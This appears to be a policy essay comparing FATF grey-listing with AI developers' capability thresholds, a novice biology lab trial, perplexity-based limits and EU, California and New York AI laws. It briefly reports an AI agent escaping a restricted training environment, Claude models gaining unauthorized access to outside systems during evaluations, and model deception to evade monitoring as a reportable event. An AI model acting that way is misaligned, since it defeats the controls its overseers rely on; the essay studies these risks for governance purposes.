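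A priority country has an observation period of 12 months, or normally two years if it is among the least developed. A group of officials from other governments then checks its progress on a set of key actions. If they agree that it has "fully or largely" addressed all of them, the process ends and the country stays off the grey list. Otherwise they draw up a new plan with deadlines, and FATF asks the government for a high-level political commitment and publicly names the country.

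A country therefore enters the process based on the numerical results of its evaluation, but how the process ends depends on people's judgment of what counts as "largely." Any government in FATF or a regional body can also nominate a country without waiting for an evaluation, if it has direct knowledge of serious problems, such as a persistent failure to help foreign investigators.

A country's review can continue even when FATF's members disagree. A unanimous proposal from the reviewing group stands unless the members reach a consensus to change it. If they cannot agree, the status quo continues, which FATF defines to include a country's progress through the review. But any public statement needs its own consensus, so a few determined governments might still be able to delay a listing.

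If a listed country misses most of its deadlines, FATF's next step is to ask its members to have their banks apply stricter checks to that country. After that, FATF can call for countermeasures. In October 2026 it was calling for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and for stricter checks on Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

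### Bosnia and Herzegovina's two listings

Bosnia and Herzegovina has been on the list twice. Dnevni avaz's *BiH Returns to FATF Gray List After Eight Years* (2026) dates the first listing from 2015 to 2018. The process that led to the second began with an evaluation report in December 2024. A FATF meeting in Helsinki recommended listing in May 2026, and on June 19 FATF added the country, 18 months after the report.

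By then the government had written a national strategy, issued guidance to firms and improved the way it used financial intelligence. FATF acknowledged this progress in its statement, which appears in Federalna's *FATF uvrstio BiH na listu zemalja pod pojačanim nadzorom* (2026), but it still wanted a good deal more. Bosnia must:

- understand its laundering and terrorist financing risks better;
- make systematic use of cooperation with other countries;
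- supervise notaries and other non-financial businesses consistently, and impose effective penalties on banks;
- keep accurate, up-to-date records of who owns companies;
- tell firms how good their suspicious activity reports are;
- investigate and prosecute more laundering;
- punish people who break the rules on declaring cash at the border;
- pursue terrorist financing actively and clarify how it interprets the offense;
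- let supervisors use their full range of penalties against firms that breach sanctions on terrorist and weapons financing.

Most of these demands concern what officials do, so new laws alone won't be enough. The demand for more prosecutions is probably the easiest to meet without reducing crime, since prosecutors could bring many small cases and avoid the large ones.

To leave the list, a country must complete its plan and then host at least five reviewers, normally for two days. The reviewers meet officials, private firms and a minister to confirm that the reforms are in place and likely to last. Namibia joined the list in February 2024 with 13 items to complete by May 2026. It left in June 2026 after showing better supervision and more prosecutions of complex laundering, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026).

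Monaco also took 28 months to leave the list, which it had joined in June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). FATF gave Monaco's reforms preliminary approval in June 2026 but still required a visit (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). Monaco came off on October 30, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while Vietnam stayed on with a warning about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

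### What a listing costs

Grey-listing hurts a country because some banks and investors decide that business there is no longer worth the trouble. FATF does not order banks to stop dealing with the country.

The largest estimate comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 countries, nearly all emerging or developing. Capital flows also depend on factors such as American interest rates, local growth and credit ratings, and researchers disagree about which to control for, so they used a machine learning technique called lasso to select the relevant variables from a long list. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country was listed. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows such as bank loans each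 fell by roughly 3 to 4 percent of GDP.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller drop of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. When they compared flows just before and just after the announcement, the drop was 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For a country that produces $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter, their main estimate means a loss of $130 million to $260 million. Kida and Paetzold's estimate, also measured against quarterly GDP, means a loss of about $760 million.

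The estimates differ partly because the two pairs measured different things. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the formal announcement by removing the effect of anything banks and investors had already done during the evaluation. Kida and Paetzold saw money start to leave a few quarters before listing, so these early reactions may well be substantial. The smaller estimate is probably the better guide to the effect of the announcement itself.

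Kida and Paetzold cite earlier research that found little effect. Kudrle's 2009 analysis of 38 tax havens found hardly any systematic effect on bank flows, and work by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro on 126 countries found no consistent effect on total flows. Collin, Cook and Soramaki used monthly payment records and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. Annual data can hide a short shock, which may explain some of the null results. On balance, a listing seems to hurt a country, but the 7.6 percent estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

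None of this shows that laundering falls, which Lagarda and Verastegui say they did not study. Kida and Paetzold found a slight rise in unexplained items in countries' international accounts, a sign that some money had moved to informal channels, where it is harder to trace.

### Laws written for the inspectors

A common objection is that governments change little beyond what evaluators look at. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2025 argument by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance with real economic costs. Bosnia's return to the list after eight years fits that description, though its standards might instead have slipped, or FATF's might have risen. Last-minute national risk assessments are another example of superficial compliance.

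FATF's main answer is the second set of grades. A country with excellent laws still fails if it gets low grades on six outcomes, and in follow-up reviews FATF normally counts only measures already in force. The new round also shortens the cycle from an average of ten years to six (FATF 2022), so a country has less time to relax between inspections. These changes make superficial compliance harder, but they don't rule it out. The visitors have only two days to judge whether a reform will last, and officials know in advance when they are coming.

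Governments can also comply too eagerly. A government might impose excessive reporting duties on charities to impress evaluators, or use the evaluation as an excuse for doing so. GIABA describes a procedure that now lets countries and others report a government for applying FATF's rules in a way that unduly disrupts legitimate non-profits. If FATF accepts the complaint, it can criticize the government publicly or, if the country is already under review, add the problem to its action plan.

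### Politics and poor countries

The evaluators' own governments will be inspected in turn, and FATF's members have the final say on every report. This resembles the conflict of interest on the European Banking Authority's board in the Danske Bank case. FATF first published its listing procedures in 2024, its president told ACAMS, an association of AML professionals (*FATF's New President Discusses Priorities, Next Round of Evaluations*). Before then, outsiders could not check whether FATF was following them.

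The 19 countries on the list in February 2021 included Albania and Zimbabwe but no member of the G7. Rich countries can afford better supervisors and more prosecutors, so their absence doesn't prove favoritism. But poorer countries bore most of the cost, and Lagarda and Verastegui found that the drop in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

FATF expects its new priorities to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in this round. Its president at the time, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, also promised closer attention to wealthy members, according to Bloomberg's *Dirty Money Watchdog Signals Greater Scrutiny of Wealthy Nations* (2024). In RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), Tom Keatinge argues that sparing poor countries is not enough and that financial centers that still help move illicit money should meet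 higher standards. He has a point, because the new rules prioritize rich countries that fail but keep the standard for passing the same for everyone, even though a weak control in a major financial center can let through far more money.

### Good grades and large scandals

Neither Denmark nor Estonia was on the grey list while money was being laundered through Danske's Estonian branch, and the United States was not on it during TD Bank's monitoring failures.

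A defender of the list could reply that FATF grades countries, not banks, and that a scandal sometimes comes to light because the authorities are competent. This defense is reasonably convincing for TD Bank, which American prosecutors brought to court, but weak for Danske, whose supervisors had years of warnings. A national grade covers thousands of firms, so it can be fair on average and still be wrong about the firm that matters most. Staying off the list means only that a country avoided four fairly generous conditions, as the invented country D did.

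### What an AI threshold could borrow

A regulator could use the same basic design for AI developers and act on weak safeguards before anyone is hurt. Publishing the conditions in advance would make it harder to relax them for a favored company. Companies would aim to meet them only narrowly, as country C did, so the regulator would also need something like FATF's nomination route to let outsiders with specific evidence start a review of a company that has passed.

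The graders should not work for the company, and preferably not for its competitors either. FATF relies on governments to assess each other partly because no higher authority could do it, whereas companies do have authorities above them.

The cure period needs the most change, because an AI developer may release several stronger models in 12 months, while a country's laws seldom become much more dangerous in that time. A developer with weak safeguards could still have time to fix them, as long as it limited access to the model in the meantime. For the exit, an unannounced test some months after the developer passed would be a better check than a scheduled visit, because it would show whether the safeguards lasted.

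The economic harm from grey-listing would be harder to reproduce for AI. Grey-listing hurts a country because foreign banks risk penalties for handling dirty money, so they have a reason to check the list. A list of AI developers with weak safeguards would have a similar effect only if cloud providers, insurers or large business customers had something to lose by ignoring it. The harm should also end when the developer fixes the problem. Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries leaving the grey list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of what they had lost, which gives a listed country less reason to fix its controls quickly.

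## Biological weapons thresholds at AI companies

FATF lists a country because its controls are weak, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their own controls in 2025 because their models had become more capable. Neither company could rule out that its model could give serious help with a biological weapon. No attack prompted either decision. Each company had set a capability threshold in advance and applied the stronger safeguards without having shown that its model had crossed that threshold.

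The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a typical threshold is a model's ability to help people with only a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy linked its thresholds to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models ran under the second level, ASL-2. According to Anthropic, this meant training models to refuse dangerous CBRN requests and guarding against opportunistic theft. The policy required a higher level if a model reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the thresholds.

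The second condition puts the burden of proof on the company, because a developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has to act as if it might be. British officials did the opposite in 2015, when they rated the risk of money laundering through digital currencies as low even though they knew little about it.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections, but it expected that a model in the near future might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore started preparing the protections early. When it released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them, but it applied them anyway. It did rule out the need for anything stricter.

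Anthropic described applying the protections to Opus 4 as a proactive choice that its policy allowed. Read literally, the policy may have required it, since the company had not determined that the model was far enough below the threshold. The test for removing the protections also looks weaker than the test for going without them in the first place. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, and a model just under the threshold would meet that test without being "sufficiently far below" it.

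The company made the decision itself, and its announcement mentions no outside body that had to approve it.

Anthropic made two changes for Opus 4. The first was to add classifiers, separate AI systems that checked what users asked and what the model answered, and blocked a narrow class of harmful CBRN information. Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around a model's safeguards reliably enough to extract long chains of useful instructions. It offered rewards to people who found such tricks and planned to retrain the classifiers on what they found. It did not try to stop every jailbreak or to hide single facts that anyone can look up. It acknowledged that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions, a smaller version of the harm banks do when they turn away honest customers.

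The second change was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had them could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls against sophisticated non-state attackers. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one gigabyte an hour (both figures are invented), copying them would take about six weeks, which would give security staff time to notice.

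### ChatGPT Agent, July 2025

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls its threshold "High". According to a June 2025 report by the technology site BGR, a model counts as High in biology if a novice with only "basic relevant training" could get "meaningful assistance" from it in producing a chemical or biological threat. OpenAI's o3 model was still below that level.

A month later the company released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to be cautious. It gave the same explanation in August for the reasoning model in GPT-5.

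ChatGPT Agent did about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities, so the scores alone don't explain why OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High but not o3. The threshold left room for judgment because it put no number on "meaningful" or "basic relevant training." FATF's reviewers have similar freedom when they decide whether a country has "largely" completed its plan.

The classification activated extra safeguards, including always-on classifiers and procedures for dealing with users who broke the rules. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the system as High before it had definitive evidence, for publishing detailed documentation, and for using outside testers.

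Once a company treats a model as High, its case for release rests on its safeguards rather than on the model being too weak to help. In AML terms, the company has conceded that inherent risk may be high and is claiming that residual risk is acceptable. Danske Bank made the same kind of claim about its Estonian customers, based on controls that no independent party had tested. OpenAI's use of outside testers makes its claim more credible than Danske's, though the testers can't show how well a patient attacker would do over several months.

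### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An experiment can at least partly settle whether a model helps a novice. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving some novices a model and others none, asking both groups to carry out a simulated version of the key steps, and comparing how often each group succeeds. Most earlier public studies covered only writing plans and looking up information. The few that involved real laboratory work were short or had ten participants or fewer.

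Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, in a four-hour course before they were assigned to groups, in how to use language models.

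The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. The safety classifiers were off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance, so they could not pick a more flattering one later.

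That measure was completing the three central tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI managed it and five without.

| Share completing all three central tasks | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Forecast by specialists and practiced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
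| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The middle row is relevant to anyone who plans to rate an unprecedented risk by asking experts, because such forecasts are rarely tested against results. The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, and they also overestimated how many people would succeed without it. But cell culture, which biologists usually learn from a mentor, turned out to be much easier for novices than the researchers had expected.

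The result does not rule out that the models helped. Few novices succeeded in either group, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 percent of unaided novices succeed, the share with AI could be from under 2 percent to about 17 percent.

The calculation used earlier for terrorist financing shows how much the null result should change someone's mind. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose an official thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely, and that a trial of a useless model would wrongly find an effect 5 percent of the time. After a null result, the probability of a doubling is

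0.5 × 0.64 / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95)

or about 40 percent, down from 50. For a tripling, the same sum gives about 22 percent. So the trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. (This counts only whether the result was statistically significant and ignores the rest of the data.)

The rest of the data suggests a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7 percent against 62.5 percent. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21.

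The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that aided participants succeeded at a typical task about 1.4 times as often as unaided participants, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. The trial's two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a seat on its advisory board. Neither had authority over the design, and the blinding and advance registration limited what a funder could have influenced.

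### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

By 2025, the best models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. Specialists wrote the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

In the trial, this mattered most in molecular cloning, where the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but asked for the right ones about as often. An expert might have caught the errors and still gained from the rest of the advice.

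Some of the work is also hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Over the weeks, the group with AI came to think less of AI, while the group without it became more convinced that they were missing out.

A third reason is that a test gives credit for each correct answer, while one bad step can ruin a long procedure. Someone who gets each of 20 steps right 95 percent of the time would average 95 percent on a test of those steps, which would look like mastery, but would get through the whole procedure only 36 percent of the time if the errors are independent.

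The participants may have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues think better training might help, and that people may become more skilled at getting useful answers. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since an attacker might have better models, special software or more experience.

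Real attacks are harder than the trial in other ways. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks as separate exercises, not as one project.

So the two kinds of test are useful for different decisions. A poor score on a written test is decent evidence that a model can't help much, so a company could clear its earlier models cheaply this way. But a high score doesn't show that a novice could succeed with the model's help. Once models beat the experts, written tests can no longer clear them, and the company can't rule out the danger unless it runs slower and more expensive tests.

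### Were the 2025 decisions right?

The trial tested some of the models that the companies had treated with caution, with the classifiers off, so it measured inherent risk directly. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices a modest benefit on average. In hindsight, Anthropic and OpenAI may have rated the risk of those models too high.

Whether they did depends on how much a model must raise a novice's chance of success to count as "meaningful assistance", and they never published that number. The pooled estimate would put the models below the threshold if it meant tripling that chance, but the trial is inconclusive if it meant raising the chance by half. The participants may also not have quite matched the people OpenAI's threshold concerns, who are novices with basic relevant training. The trial excluded anyone who had spent more than two weeks on the relevant kinds of laboratory work.

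The companies could not have waited for the trial's results in any case. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the trial was still running, and the paper came out six months after the last session. By then the models it had tested were no longer the most important ones to assess. An assessor who insists on laboratory evidence will always have good evidence only about older models, so a precautionary rule has to cover new models until they are tested. The burden of precaution was also fairly low here, since the companies still released the models and Anthropic described the extra computing cost as moderate. A rule that blocked release would need stronger grounds.

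### Anthropic's process in 2026

Anthropic kept using ASL-3 protections after the model that prompted them, and released Claude Opus 4.6 under the same standard in 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but argued that the process behind it was "breaking down" and was not on course to get the answer reliably right for Opus 5.

Anthropic also published Risk Reports that covered several models and types of danger together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February 2026 report's section on AI systems that automate research. Anthropic showed METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR noted that the section relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, such as the company's own tests and its monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR had more information than Danske's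 supervisors did, but the evidence came from Anthropic, and the review did not cover biology.

The next report came out in August but described the situation as of July 15. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Anthropic's report also covered a model the company had not released, which scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for its researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for the earlier Mythos Preview. Including that model was an improvement on assessments tied to a product launch, because a company that checks its thresholds only before a launch would never have to assess a model it kept for its own use, even though someone could still steal it.

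The company that built the model therefore remains in charge of the threshold. Unless a law or an agreement with competitors fixes the threshold, the company can also change it, and is more tempted to do so if a rival releases a similar model with fewer safeguards.

### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit that companies could share. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

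A language model first learns, in a stage called pretraining, to predict the next piece of a text, or token. To measure how well it has learned, researchers give it text it has never seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

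Limits on computing power, like the one in the know-your-customer scheme for cloud companies, go out of date as training becomes more efficient. Perplexity measures the result of training, so it would reflect the improvement.

Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

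On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a policy based on the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. To pass a limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted the first limit to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set that limit, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Britain's 2015 warning about digital currencies had the same gaps.

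Altman and Brockman said shared rules were necessary because a company that is cautious on its own puts itself at a disadvantage. In September an AI agent had broken out of a restricted training environment at OpenAI. In response, the company halted work on its strongest models for a time, which was an escalation after an incident, though a fairly small one. It said the halt had made it lose ground to competitors.

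Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed Pachocki's openness, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and behave as assistants. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own difficulties in making models behave as intended. Companies could also spend the time finding better ways to train.

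Models can improve a great deal without a lower loss. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated that models that anyone can download improve, when their perplexity stays the same, about half as fast as the best such models improve overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same of the leading companies, but if it held for them, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

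*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that companies could also game the measure. A model has infinite perplexity if it gives zero probability to any token that then appears. A model that never wrote the letter Z could therefore be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity on any text containing it.

A company could conceal its progress more subtly. Suppose one symbol makes up one in every 1,000 tokens of the test text, and the company trains its model to assign that symbol such a low probability that each appearance adds 100 to the loss. The average loss rises by 0.1. At OpenAI's recent pace, and in the same units, that would conceal nearly eight months of progress. A competent auditor who could read the training code and data would probably catch this. A company that changed its training goal or how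 it divides text into tokens would be harder to judge, because it might have honest reasons for doing so.

Larsen and colleagues, who write for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, still favor the proposal. Like Anthropic, they expect that companies under a cap would keep discovering better training methods, and they worry that progress would jump if the cap ended or someone broke it. But they think a delay is worth having and that companies could improve a flawed standard once it existed. They would want a reasonable third party to run it. Pachocki had not named one. He had conceded several weaknesses and proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan did not reject the idea outright, but wrote that a complete system of limits would need to reduce the drawbacks of loss.

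Perplexity is a poor threshold for biological weapons. It can't show whether a novice with the model could grow cells, and even written biology tests, which are much closer to the subject, have failed to show that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one tracking measure among others, and it could have a modest use here as a signal that old test results have expired. A developer could promise to repeat a laboratory trial each time its loss fell by, say, 0.05. It would have less reason to cheat than under a cap, since crossing the line would require it to run a trial rather than give up a model. A new trial would have been due about every 27 months at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but would be due every four months at the pace of 2026, which is less time than Hong and colleagues needed to publish their results after the last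 session.

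## European and American rules for AI harms that have not happened

A company that sets its own safety threshold can loosen it when a competitor is less careful, and governments have begun to restrict that freedom. By December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and a California law, SB 53, were binding on the largest developers, and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) All four are meant to get developers to guard against severe harms that have never happened, but they mostly let developers decide how much risk is too much.

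### The European method

The AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk," roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The harm only has to be reasonably foreseeable. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The companies must test these models, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

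The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as the default way to demonstrate compliance, although it is not legally binding. A company may refuse to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, but it must then show by other means that it complies with the Act.

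The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. These developers must first identify the risks their models pose. They must always consider four, even if there are no recorded cases: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.

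The next step is analysis. The developer gathers evidence that doesn't depend on its model, such as past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews, and then tests the model. From this it estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate may be a probability, a score or a verbal description, so it need not be more precise than FATF's scale of 1 to 10.

The developer then compares the result with its risk tiers, which work like the capability thresholds in company frameworks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Each developer chooses its own risk tolerance, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, stresses that developers must define the tiers in advance so they can't adjust that tolerance just before a release.

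In the last step, the developer decides whether to go ahead. It should do so only if every systemic risk is acceptable with a safety margin added for uncertainty. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the risks, or restrict or withhold the model.

The size of the margin can decide whether a developer can release a model. Suppose a developer decides that a model reaches an unacceptable tier if it doubles a novice's chance of success in the laboratory. The estimate from the trial with 153 novices was about 1.4 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A developer that adds 20 percent to the central estimate gets about 1.7 and can release the model, but one that uses the top of the range gets 2.62 and can't. The Code requires a margin but doesn't fix its size, so both could say they had followed it.

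Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they release it, but they don't need the office's approval. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. If they found nobody suitable, they must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. This is a better rule than Danske Bank's, which counted an untested control as a working one.

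### What the Commission can enforce

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Act gave the Commission no power to enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and tell developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

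These powers let the Commission act before anyone is hurt, since a developer can break the law just by failing to assess a risk properly. The Commission may be slow to use them, as it was with its power to update its money laundering assessment between editions.

### California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

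The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The law sets no numerical threshold for how likely the harm must be.

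California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining its thresholds for identifying dangerous abilities, how it reduces the risk, and how it uses outside assessors. The developer must publish and explain any important change to the framework within 30 days, and it must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the law extends protections for whistleblowers, and such protections would have been useful at Danske.

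The California Legislature also requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This partly closes the gap left by company policies that require checks only before a model's launch.

New York nearly went further, as the legislature's original RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, dropped the ban and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. Her objection was reasonable, since a company could not know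 in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. But the ban was the only part of the bill that would have let someone other than the developer decide a risk was too high.

New York's act still differs from California's in letting a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services write rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The department already enforces AML rules at banks. In 2020 it fined Deutsche Bank $150 million, partly over the bank's dealings with Danske's Estonian branch. It therefore has experience checking whether a company's controls work, but not testing AI models.

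The penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every 26 minutes. The New York governor's office announced a limit of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a cap of $1 million per violation. New York's original bill allowed up to $30 million.

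### Deadlines for reporting incidents

All three laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. Under the European Code, the deadline depends on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A signatory must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved.

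Reporting duties that begin only after a death do little to prevent the first catastrophe, so duties that cover events that could precede one are more useful. California requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. This is the closest the law comes to a suspicious activity report about a model, and the conditions are strict enough that the state is unlikely to receive more reports than it can handle.

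The thresholds for reporting may be too high. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during evaluations (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar testing incidents. If nobody was injured and the model did not deceive its developer, California's law would probably not have required a report. The European Code might have, if the breach was serious enough. An assessor of loss-of-control risk would want to know about all such cases, because the only cases so far are near misses.

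California lets the public report incidents too. It exempts incident reports from its public records law, which should make companies more candid but means outsiders must rely on the state's annual summary.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so Congress is the greater threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

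In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which included a three-year restriction on state rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Their revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. It would create tiers of obligations and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders against a developer over an imminent catastrophic risk, a power neither state has given its own officials.

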